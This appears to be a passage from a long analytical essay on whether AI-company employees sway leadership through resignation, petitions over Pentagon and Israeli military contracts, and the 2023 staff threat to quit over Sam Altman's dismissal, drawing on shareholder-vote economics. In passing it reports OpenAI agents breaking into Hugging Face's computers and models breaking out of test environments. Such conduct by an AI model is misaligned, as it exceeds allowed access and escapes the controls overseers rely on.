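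DeepMind's history also suggests that if researchers' power is about to decline, they have more to gain from a right that someone can enforce later than from a promise. Before the sale in 2014, DeepMind's founders turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much, because Mark Zuckerberg would not accept an independent ethics board. Google agreed to a board and promised that armies would never use DeepMind's technology. According to Lovely, the board met once, in 2015, and the military promise lasted about a decade. The founders had their greatest leverage when they could still sell to someone else, but the concessions they won did not last once they worked for Google.

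### One person's exit: Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at Anthropic and OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from vast amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superhuman AI that improves itself.

Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his stock there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Nolan (2026) reported that week in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that the company was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon still had a financial interest in the industry because he owned OpenAI stock, but he could no longer profit from Anthropic's rise, which made it harder to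 dismiss his warning as marketing.

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners. He left because he expected the company to get worse, whereas the customers Hirschman describes leave after a company already has.

Coxon's main appeal was to other researchers. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) quoted him asking whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". He asked colleagues to speak up and did not tell them to resign, although Nolan described this as a call to follow Coxon's lead. He set no deadline or required number of signatures. He suggested in one post that a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities might be necessary, but he had not made his departure conditional on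 anything, so Anthropic could not have kept him by making concessions.

In the bargaining model, one departure would have almost no effect on leadership, so any effect had to come through other people. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, an Associated Press article, that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By comparison, the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, counts about 6 million views for the 2024 announcement that Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher, was leaving OpenAI.

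Paddo attributed the difference to the colleagues who confirmed what Coxon had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, also agreed publicly. Their support carried weight because they still worked at the company. Forlini's explanation was that the public was already anxious after OpenAI's agents had broken into the computers of another AI company, Hugging Face. Both explanations are plausible, and the viewing figures are not enough to tell which is right.

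One Anthropic employee responded to the resignation by writing "This is what we've all been saying" in an internal chat that the New York Times saw, according to Egypt Independent's *Anthropic AI researcher Jacob Coxon quits, sparking greater concerns about AI safety* (2026). About a dozen employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google described efforts to organise through encrypted chats and private dinners, including a push for executives to pause development. Others voiced their concerns in public. In Granovetter's terms, Coxon's example met many people's threshold for speaking. The threshold for quitting is much higher, and none of these reports describes a wave of resignations.

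Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1 percent better chance of survival. Making such a statement requires no sacrifice. But if he and others meant it, money was not their main reason for staying. They may have doubted that one more resignation would improve the odds by anything like 1 percent.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded within days. On 12 September he published an essay arguing for slower development, and the next day he told CNN, as quoted by paddo, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." He also said "We need to slow down" in an interview for CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. But he wrote in the essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed placing independent watchdogs inside AI companies, and according to Slashdot's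 summary of the CNN report, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had agreed.

On the scale set out earlier, Coxon's resignation was followed by an explanation and changed wording. If the watchdogs gained real access, that would count as a change in what companies do, and Coxon had urged people to press for more transparency. The temporary ban he had suggested did not happen.

It is doubtful how much of even this was due to Coxon. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* reported that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a petition in July for a way to pace development deliberately. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown days before Coxon resigned, and Amodei had long favoured mandatory government checks on new models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some work after their models broke out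 of test environments. Amodei may well have been planning his essay before 8 September. Coxon probably affected the essay's timing and the size of its audience more than its contents, though only Anthropic's internal drafts could settle that.

Forlini complained that Coxon had been vague. Coxon did not name a project to shut down or an executive who should leave, and produced no documents. That made it easier for Amodei to agree with Coxon, because accepting that AI is dangerous did not commit Anthropic to any particular action. A demand to delay one named model until it had passed a specified test would have been harder to answer with an essay.

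*Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), a post on the legal blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, asked whether Coxon would have done more good by staying to argue from within. A researcher four months into the job probably had little influence over company strategy, and Coxon said he had resigned partly out of hopelessness. By leaving, he reached more people than he could have in any meeting, but Anthropic lost an employee who was prepared to object.

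### Who stays behind

If the most worried employees leave first, a company can become less cautious without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 30 people in a team of 100 oppose a plan. The 15 strongest objectors resign, and the company hires 15 people who accept the plan. Opposition falls from 30 percent to 15 percent, and leaders who poll the team may think they have persuaded the objectors.

The losses could also make later protest harder to start, because the strongest objectors are often the people willing to act first. If the employees with thresholds from 0 to 9 leave one at a time over several years, and their colleagues stop counting them among those who have acted, the other 90 will each be waiting for at least ten people to act before them, and none will act no matter how many object.

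Leaders may even encourage such departures. Hirschman observed that Latin American rulers had long been happy for their opponents to go into exile. Coinbase similarly encouraged dissenting employees to leave in 2020 by offering them severance. Warren's advice to make exit affordable would have helped those employees, but affordable exits also helped Armstrong get the quieter workplace he wanted.

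There is some evidence of this kind of sorting in AI. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers responsible for building safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly left their jobs in one week of February 2026. Anthropic exists because its founders quit OpenAI. Coxon, who worked at both, wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood them well. We would expect this difference if worried people had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, but it is one man's impression, and the companies may have recruited different people from the start.

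Other evidence suggests that the most worried people have not all left. Marks wrote that at AI companies "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", which would be surprising if concern usually drove people out. The July petition came from current employees.

Because of the departures that created Anthropic, a researcher at OpenAI who objects to a decision can now threaten to join a well-funded rival with a stronger reputation for safety, which makes the threat to leave easier to believe. But Coxon argued that Anthropic had "largely initiated" the race to self-improving AI and pushed OpenAI to move faster. If he is right, the departures also gave OpenAI a stronger reason to ignore its remaining critics.

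A company that surveys its staff could measure the sorting directly by comparing the answers of people who later resigned with those of the people who stayed and of the recruits who replaced them.

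## Whether petitions and non-binding votes change decisions

Leaders can legally ignore a petition or a staff poll. If they change course anyway, it is probably because they learned something new or now expect resignations or bad publicity if they carry on. Economists have studied both possibilities, mainly in shareholder votes, which are often only advisory at American companies.

### When leaders can learn from a vote

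*Nonbinding Voting for Shareholder Proposals* (Levit and Malenko, 2011) presents a mathematical model of advisory votes. Each shareholder has some private information about whether a proposal would benefit the company, and the manager decides after seeing the vote tally. In this model, the manager learns something from the tally if the manager and shareholders have similar interests, but nothing if their interests are far apart. A binding vote in the model always conveys some information.

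People who disagree with a manager cannot simply vote honestly, because a vote matters only when it changes the manager's decision, and a careful voter takes this into account.

Suppose 101 employees are deciding whether to sign a petition against a contract that has a 50 percent chance of being harmful. Each has seen a different part of the project and formed an opinion that is right 60 percent of the time. The employees want to drop the contract if it is more likely than not to be harmful, but the chief executive wants to be 90 percent sure that it is harmful before dropping it. If everyone signs honestly, 53 signatures imply an 88 percent chance of harm and 54 imply a 94 percent chance, so the chief executive drops the contract only if at least 54 employees sign.

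An engineer who has seen nothing wrong can change the outcome only if exactly 53 of her colleagues sign. In that case, 53 people have seen signs of harm and 48, including her, have not. The chance of harm is then 88 percent, which is more than enough to justify signing despite her own evidence. Everyone else who has seen nothing wrong can reason the same way, so all 101 employees sign. The chief executive learns nothing from the number, and the contract goes ahead.

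If the chief executive needed to be only 60 percent sure, 51 signatures would be enough. The engineer's signature would then matter only if her colleagues had split 50 to 50. Adding her own evidence would put the chance of harm at 40 percent, so she would not sign, and the count would be informative. A binding majority vote also works, because the threshold stays at 51 however sceptical the chief executive is.

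In *Public Protests and Policy Making*, Battaglini (2017) showed that a larger petition does not solve this problem if each signer knows too little. Having better-informed signers can solve it. If the 101 employees were each right 95 percent of the time, 51 honest signatures would convince even the demanding chief executive, and the engineer would have no reason to sign against her own evidence. Leaders may therefore learn more from a few dozen people who work on a project than from thousands who have read about it in the news.

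*Social Groups and the Effectiveness of Protests* (Battaglini, Morton and Patacchini, 2020) reports experiments in a laboratory and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. Participants who could protest were less calculating than the theory predicted and revealed more of their information. But when their interests conflicted more with the decision maker's, their protests were less informative and the decision maker gave them less attention. Protests became more informative when participants could share what they knew in groups before protesting. Google may therefore have made its employees' petitions less useful to its executives by closing internal forums.

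A petition can also be more informative if signing it takes effort or carries risk. *Information Aggregation in Large Protests* (Ekmekci and Lauermann, 2024) models a group in which some people sign regardless of the evidence, which makes the count harder to interpret. Others weigh the effort or risk, and will accept more of it if they have seen signs of harm. A named signature at a company that has dismissed protesters may thus be more persuasive than an anonymous one. Ekmekci and Lauermann also found that leaders who are already confident of their decision may learn nothing, because persuading them would take more evidence than people are willing to provide.

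*Non-binding Voting for Shareholder Proposals*, Levit and Malenko's 2010 summary of their work, considers an activist investor who can threaten to replace management. Such an investor makes advisory votes more informative only if the investor and the other shareholders want substantially different things. One possible explanation is that an overeager activist gives doubtful shareholders a reason to vote no, because a yes might start a fight over a bad proposal. An employee might similarly hesitate to sign a petition if some colleagues would treat a long list of names as a signal to walk out.

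These models assume that both sides would agree if they knew all the facts, which is often untrue of military work. Even when an executive and an engineer both know exactly how an army will use an AI model, the executive may want to sell it and the engineer may object. In that case, the executive learns little about the contract from a petition, but may learn how many employees are angry enough to leave.

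### Evidence from shareholder votes

Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben's *Board of Directors' Responsiveness to Shareholders* tracks 620 non-binding proposals on corporate governance that won a majority between 1997 and 2004. Boards had opposed almost all of them, so adopting one usually meant reversing their position. They adopted 31 percent within a year and about half eventually. The adoption rate rose from 16 percent (5 of 31) for proposals that won a majority in 1997 to 42 percent (66 of 156) for those that did in 2003, after the Enron scandal had made investors more demanding. Bristol-Myers Squibb, a drug company, ignored majorities for the same proposal six years in a row.

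Boards were more likely to adopt a proposal if it won a large majority, or if a union or a big institutional shareholder submitted it. Ertimur and her co-authors acknowledged that large majorities may predict adoption partly because better proposals attract more votes. Directors who adopted a proposal were about a fifth less likely to lose their seats.

They left out social and environmental proposals, which are closer to what AI employees usually petition about. *Boards act on 37% of majority-backed ESG proposals, investors say* (Sherry, 2023) describes a survey of investors whose environmental, social and governance proposals had won majorities. The investors thought companies had fully implemented 23 percent of the proposals and partly implemented another 14 percent. They were judging the response to their own proposals, so they might have been hard to satisfy.

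Most listed American companies must hold regular advisory shareholder votes on executive pay. Shareholders almost always approve, with average support of about 93 percent. The economist John Barry nevertheless estimated, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Much Impact Does Say-on-Pay Have on Executive Compensation?* (2024), that an annual vote lowers chief executives' pay by about 6.6 percent, because boards offer less to avoid an embarrassing defeat. In his model, a binding vote would restrain pay less, because a defeat would freeze pay at the previous year's level and shareholders would hesitate to impose an outdated package on the company.

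Other researchers have reached different conclusions about pay. *The Effect of the Say-on-Pay Vote in the United States* compared companies that had to hold the votes with smaller ones that were exempt, and found that the requirement increased pay. In *Say on Pay, Shareholder Voice, and Firm Performance*, Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe compared companies where shareholder proposals to introduce a regular pay vote narrowly passed with those where they narrowly failed. Introducing the vote raised a company's market value by about 4 percent but had little effect on pay. They suggested that it acts as a regular vote of confidence in the chief executive. Advisory votes can evidently change how a company is run, though not always on the matter put to the vote.

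This evidence applies only partly to employees. Most shareholders can eventually replace directors who ignore them, whereas employees can only leave. Even shareholders have little power where founders control the votes. In June 2018, some Google employees and an investment firm proposed that Alphabet tie executives' pay to diversity targets. Shareholders voted the proposal down, and Fortune pointed out that the founders' extra votes made such proposals unwinnable in practice.

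Pay votes are also held regularly and have an informal pass mark, usually 70 percent, so boards can plan to avoid a bad result. Employees usually start a petition after leaders have made a decision, and a petition counts only supporters. If 1,000 people sign, the employees who didn't may disagree, be afraid to sign or never have heard of it. A company that polled all its staff each year on its military contracts would come much closer than a petition to reproducing the effect Barry describes.

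### Google and Project Maven

The best-known successful employee petition at an AI company opposed Project Maven, in which Google supplied the Pentagon with AI to analyse drone footage. In spring 2018, employees asked Sundar Pichai to cancel the contract and promise that Google and its contractors would never "build warfare technology". Google initially defended the contract as only a test. More than 3,000 employees had signed by April, and about a dozen were resigning by May, according to Fortune (2018). The petition eventually gathered about 4,000 signatures.

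At the start of June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would not renew the contract. Android Authority's *Google to end controversial military AI work after employee backlash* (2018) reported that she said the backlash had been bad for the company. Pichai then published AI principles in which Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The pledge was narrower than the petition's demand, because Pichai said Google would continue to work with the military in other areas.

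Google let the contract expire in March 2019. It also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit the new principles and partly because it lacked some of the required certifications. The withdrawal is evidence that the change went beyond one small contract. But in 2022 Google won a share of another large Pentagon cloud contract, and in February 2025 it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles.

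On the scale of effects, this counts as a reversed decision, and the reversal lasted several years. Greene's explanation is unusually direct evidence that employees influenced the decision, though she was speaking to employees she wanted to calm. The contract was also cheap to give up, because it was worth a few million dollars, according to The Next Web.

The protest by Google's employees constrained the company's leaders but did not stop the Pentagon from using AI to analyse drone footage, because the data-analysis company Palantir took over the work. Maven has since grown into a $13 billion programme, according to Tom's Hardware.

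### Microsoft and Israeli military intelligence

Microsoft's 2025 restriction of services to an Israeli military unit is harder to credit to employees. Since 2024, a group of them had petitioned and disrupted company events to press Microsoft to end its contracts with the Israeli military. In May 2025, Microsoft said its reviews had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

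On 6 August the Guardian, working with two Israeli publications, reported that the intelligence agency Unit 8200 was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft ordered a new review within days. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. The rest of its work for the ministry continued.

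Microsoft's concession counts as a change of terms. The timing suggests that the press report mattered most, because more than a year of protest had not produced a similar concession and Microsoft acted seven weeks after the report was published. Protesters had also occupied Smith's office in late August, which probably kept up the pressure. The reporters had relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and sources inside the company, so some employees may have had more influence by giving journalists information than their colleagues had by signing petitions.

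### OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

On 26 February 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI began signing a joint letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". Anthropic was refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the signers urged their own leaders to refuse as well. They wrote that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making them fear that one of them would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The organisers verified signatures but let people sign anonymously.

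More than 160 people from Google and 40 from OpenAI had signed the open letter by that evening, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that the total soon passed 450, with almost 400 from Google. By 10 March it had reached nearly 900, according to Fortune (2026), which also covered a court brief that employees of the rival companies had filed in support of Anthropic. The signers were a small fraction of the staff at each company, since Alphabet employed nearly 200,000 people and OpenAI several thousand.

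OpenAI made its agreement with the Pentagon the day after the letter appeared. According to Fortune (2026), Sam Altman had told staff that the government was willing to write OpenAI's own limits into the contract, including those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. But the agreement allowed use for "all lawful purposes" and relied on technical safeguards and references to existing law. Leo Gao, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, publicly called the additional restrictions "window dressing". Altman admitted over the weekend that the deal "was definitely rushed" and later described it as opportunistic and sloppy.

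One change in the terms concerned data that the Pentagon can buy legally, such as Americans' phone locations. Critics had asked whether it could use OpenAI's models to analyse this data. During Altman's public question session that weekend, Katrina Mulligan, who led OpenAI's national security partnerships, replied that the company could not protect against an agency buying such data, according to Kahn. On Monday 2 March, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) announced new language that ruled out domestic surveillance of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use the service.

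This counts as changed terms, the fourth level of the scale, if the new language binds the Pentagon. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) relayed a report that the two sides had not formally signed the new language as of 3 March. The Intercept (2026) doubted the company's assurances, and outsiders could not check them against the full contract, which OpenAI said it was not allowed to publish. The announced additions dealt with surveillance, so people who objected mainly to autonomous weapons gained little. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, left over the controversy.

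Altman announced the amendments by reposting a message he had written to staff, which suggests he wanted to reassure them. But customers were angry too: uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295 percent in one day, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will amend Defense Department deal to prevent mass surveillance*, and Claude overtook it in Apple's App Store. Employees and customers wanted similar things at the same time, so the outcome does not show which group persuaded Altman.

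### Google's classified contract

In February, more than 100 AI employees at Google wrote to the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to ask for the same limits that Anthropic wanted, according to The Decoder. Dean looked like a promising ally because he had written that month that mass surveillance violates the American constitution (Transformer, *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*).

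In late April, about 600 employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to reject all classified work. They argued that Google could not otherwise be sure of preventing harmful uses, because its employees would not be able to see them. Google agreed to the classified contract anyway, and allowed the Pentagon to use its Gemini models for "any lawful" purpose. The letter later reached about 1,000 signatures, but Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to do so.

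Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent Google's deal with the Pentagon. The contract says that Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), lawyers and other experts said this wording does not oblige the Pentagon to do anything. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee against some kinds of surveillance. He also read Google's terms as requiring the company to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful use.

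The letter had no visible effect on the contract. The memo might count as an explanation, though one DeepMind researcher complained that it did not even acknowledge the agreement. DeepMind staff in Britain also voted on union representation.

But Google did turn down some military work that year. On 11 February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice control for swarms of drones. It publicly blamed a lack of resources, but The Next Web reported that internal records showed the decision followed an ethics review. The withdrawal came two weeks before the joint letter, so the letter cannot have caused it. The review might be a lasting result of the Maven protest, executives might have expected another protest, or the decision might have had nothing to do with staff pressure.

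### Why the results differed

| Case | Pressure from employees | Result | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | About 4,000 signatures and a dozen resignations | Google let the Maven contract expire and pledged not to build AI weapons | Reversal, lasting several years |
| Microsoft, 2025 | Petitions, disruptions and leaks | Microsoft disabled some services for one military unit | Changed terms |
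| OpenAI, 2026 | Joint letter, public criticism and at least one resignation | OpenAI kept the contract but announced tighter limits on surveillance | Changed terms, if binding |
| Google, 2026 | About 1,000 signatures | Google signed the contract and defended its military work | No effect, or an explanation |

One difference between Google's two petitions is their size. Nearly 5 percent of Alphabet's roughly 85,000 employees in spring 2018 signed the Maven petition, while about 0.5 percent of employees signed the 2026 letter. But a petition may be small because of fear or secrecy. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues had not heard about the contract, and some did not know there was a letter. Size also cannot explain why OpenAI made concessions when only a small part of its staff had signed anything.

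Former employees blame the labour market. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said layoffs had weakened tech workers and that companies hoped AI would replace some engineers. This explanation is plausible for ordinary software engineers, but less so for the researchers who build Gemini, whose pay has reached record levels.

Google could also argue in 2026 that refusing would achieve little, because OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. Their acceptance left dissatisfied researchers with fewer places to go. But Google withdrew from Maven in 2018 even though Palantir was ready to take it over.

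Government pressure is a better explanation for the change at Google. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the government ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. It had done nothing similar to Google over Maven. In the bargaining model described earlier, the threat of such a punishment makes conceding to employees worse for the company, so leaders would have to expect many more resignations before they changed the decision. Google's leaders had also become more willing to do military work before the petition began, as they showed by dropping the weapons pledge in 2025.

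OpenAI and Google faced the same government and labour market that spring, so neither factor explains why only OpenAI made concessions. OpenAI was visibly losing customers, while Google's deal attracted much less public anger. OpenAI's critics could also win some changes by asking for tighter wording, which the Pentagon accepted within days, whereas Google's employees asked their company to give up classified work altogether.

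The cases suggest that petitions work best when leaders have to give up little and people outside the company want the same thing. The evidence that employees can succeed mostly by themselves comes from Maven, where customers did not boycott Google but the contract was small. None of the four cases shows a petition alone persuading leaders to give up something very valuable.

### Collections of cases

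A larger set of cases could test this pattern, but the existing collections don't suit this well. Haydn Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, surveyed six years of campaigns and found some notable successes, including Maven. He attributed them to AI researchers' shared culture and the high demand for their skills, and warned that future success depended on both. His survey is now mainly useful as history, because it ends before the companies' recent Pentagon contracts and the boom that followed ChatGPT.

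Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan have documented a much wider range of protests through Collective Action in Tech, a public archive of actions by technology workers. In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (2021), they examined how workers justify having a say over AI. Some workers argue that they are subject to the technology themselves, others that they should control what they make, and others that they know the systems best. Only the last argument gives leaders a reason to treat a petition as evidence about the product.

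A success rate calculated from public cases would be misleading. If employees started 100 petitions and 10 succeeded, but journalists reported 8 of the successes and only 20 of the 90 failures, the public record would show a success rate of 29 percent instead of 10 percent. Public cases can also understate the success rate, because the record omits plans that executives drop quietly, while a company that refuses to listen may provoke a widely reported protest.

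Researchers would also have to decide what counts as success. All four cases in the table would be successes if any response from leadership counted, since even Google's 2026 memo was a response, but only Maven would be if the contract had to be cancelled.

### Asking the staff directly

The July 2026 petition "Pacing the Frontier" showed how many employees supported it but not how many opposed it. A poll could have counted both, but there is no public record of an AI company asking its whole staff to vote on whether to release a model.

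Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the technical report published with the model in November 2025, describes a survey of 18 employees, most of them among the heaviest users of the company's coding tool. Anthropic asked them whether the model could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, because a model with that ability would need stronger safeguards under the company's safety policy. None of the 18 thought it could.

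Anthropic surveyed 18 people, chosen for their experience with the model, about what it could do, not about whether to release it. The company treated their answers as evidence, alongside other tests, and its leaders made the decision. Choosing people this way is sensible for a technical question, but 18 people cannot represent the opinions of thousands.

Even a factual survey can have the problem that Levit and Malenko identified. If employees know that a "yes" would delay a release, one may say "no" to protect the value of their stock, and another may say "yes" to slow the company down. Leaders could reduce the problem by asking for details that others can check, such as which research tasks the model failed and how much help it needed.

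### What would settle the question

The companies probably have better evidence about past cases. OpenAI's drafts and messages from 27 February to 2 March 2026 could show when its leaders decided to ask for each new clause, and whether they were discussing employees or customers at the time. Google's records could show whether its executives considered rejecting classified work after they received the letter, or had already made a final decision by then.

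A company could ask its executives to record a provisional decision before they see the results of a staff poll. An outside auditor could keep the record and later compare it with what the company did. If executives changed their plans more often when opposition was strong, and cited the poll as a reason at the time, that would be good evidence of influence. The company would need to do this for ordinary decisions as well as controversial ones, and publish the results even when the poll made no difference.

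Companies could also adopt a rule that the board must review any petition signed by, say, 5 percent of staff. Researchers could then compare petitions that just reached the threshold with petitions that just missed it, much as Cuñat and co-authors compared close shareholder votes. A clear answer would require many petitions, so several companies would probably have to adopt the same rule. They would probably also have to record every petition from the day it began, because organisers who were a few names short would try hard to find them.

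## Whether a collective threat to quit changes decisions

OpenAI's staff jointly threatened to leave in November 2023, after the company's board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was chief executive again within five days. The employees who petitioned Google and OpenAI over military work made no such threat. Of the mass threats to quit at AI companies, the one over Altman's dismissal is by far the best documented. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, later sued Altman and the company for abandoning its nonprofit mission, and his lawyers obtained private messages and sworn testimony from most of the people involved.

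The documents are an incomplete record, because Musk's side selected them to support his claims, as GeekWire noted after reviewing more than 200 of them. The jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 after the company's lawyers argued that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict therefore did not settle who was right about Altman's dismissal.

### Five days in November

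In 2023 a six-member nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. Three members worked at the company: Altman, Greg Brockman (president) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist). The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, were outsiders who owned no stake in it. The outsiders had come to distrust Altman and asked Sutskever to put his own concerns in writing. Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", according to Fortune (2026). Most of the screenshots in his 52-page memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer.

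On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). They told Altman at noon on Friday and announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, got 10 to 15 minutes' warning.

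When Sutskever spoke to staff that afternoon, at least two people asked him whether the dismissal was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover", Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues reported in The Information. Brockman, whom the board had removed as a director, resigned from the company within hours. Senior researchers Jakub Pachocki (then director of research), Aleksander Madry and Szymon Sidor also resigned that night, according to The Information. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman that they would resign too.

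On Saturday morning Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, texted Altman that he had "one idea". By evening the company's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary where Altman and his colleagues could work. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and the stock they stood to lose would cost about $25 billion.

After Altman's dismissal, OpenAI's directors explored their own alternative, a merger with Anthropic. Drew reported in The Information that, according to Sutskever's deposition, Anthropic at first expressed "excitement". The merger might have put Dario Amodei in charge of both companies, but the talks failed.

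With Microsoft's help, Altman spent Sunday negotiating with the directors. They decided against him and hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati. Efrati's *Dozens of Staffers Quit OpenAI After Sutskever Says Altman Won’t Return* reports that dozens of employees announced internally that they were quitting when Sutskever told them Altman would not return. Late that night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman, Brockman and members of their team.

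In the staff letter, which became public on Monday, the signers threatened to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. The signers wrote that the directors lacked "the competence to oversee OpenAI" (Fortune, 2023). More than 500 people had signed by the morning, and 747 out of 770, or 97 percent, had signed by the end of the day, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever, himself a director, was among them, but the other three directors had still not met the signers' demands.

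They settled on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director, and accepted an investigation into his conduct. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Former Twitter chairman Bret Taylor and economist Lawrence Summers joined it. Fortune (2024) reported that the law firm that investigated blamed the dismissal on a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board, and that he became a director again in March 2024.

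Judged by the scale of effects, the staff got a reversal that lasted. Altman was still running the company in 2026.

### How the letter came about

Murati was the first to sign the employees' letter, and early on Monday she called it "our petition" in a text to Scott. Some version of it existed before most of the staff had signed. In a 78-message exchange that began on Sunday evening, Altman asked her whether it was time to send the letter to the board. She answered that it "wouldn't matter" because the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

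Investors may have helped with the wording. Shontell (2023) wrote in *The OpenAI saga is far from over* that she understood one of the venture capital firms had worked on the draft. Altman and Brockman may also have been canvassing staff directly. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of the two men phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup".

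Ordinary employees supplied nearly all the names on the letter, but the movement was not theirs alone. The most senior manager still at the company headed the list, and Altman, who stood to get his job back, discussed when to send the letter.

Most of the signers also knew very little about why the board had acted. The directors gave them almost no explanation, and Toner testified that Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her complaints had influenced the decision. An employee who saw Murati's name at the top of the letter could not have guessed that she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. The 747 signatures were therefore poor evidence about whether he deserved to lose his job, though they were much better evidence that the company might soon have no staff.

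### Why people signed

At least some employees were genuinely loyal to Altman. Pachocki, Madry and Sidor resigned on Friday night, before Microsoft had made any offer, and gave up stock that still had value. Hundreds of others posted hearts or the sentence "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which required no sacrifice.

Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. They were about to sell some of their shares to the investment firm Thrive Capital and possibly others, at an $86 billion valuation of OpenAI. The sale was due to close at the start of December, and Shontell thought it was "as good as dead" without Altman. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) described a text in which OpenAI's chief operating officer put the cost of paying employees for their equity at $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested shares. The lower figure averages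 over $30 million per employee, though actual holdings must have been very uneven.

DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* reports that one employee admitted to Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake". If employees had fully trusted Microsoft to match their equity, they would have had little financial reason to prefer Altman's return to moving there. Many evidently did not want to move. A former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked".

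Others signed because they thought the company would collapse. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, testified that she had feared OpenAI's staff would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She thought Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. Sutskever gave a similar explanation for turning against his own decision. He testified that he had not been worried about losing his vested stock, which was worth about $4 billion.

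Fear that the company would collapse could spread among employees without changing anyone's opinion of Altman. Someone who expected 700 colleagues to leave had little reason to stay, so each new signature made it easier for the next person to sign, much as in Granovetter's threshold model.

Social pressure probably mattered most for those who signed last. Some employees later said they had felt pushed into signing, according to Wccftech's account of the same interviews. Once the letter had 700 names, refusing to sign was unlikely to save the board, but it would leave an employee among the few who had not supported the returning chief executive, a group of only 23 by Monday night. The first few hundred signatures are therefore better evidence of what employees wanted than the last few hundred.

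Employees could sign the same letter because they admired Altman, wanted to sell shares or distrusted Microsoft. A secret ballot on the Sunday might have shown how many would have kept Altman if the company had been safe with or without him, but nobody held one, and there are too few anonymous interviews to estimate the number.

### What Microsoft and the investors contributed

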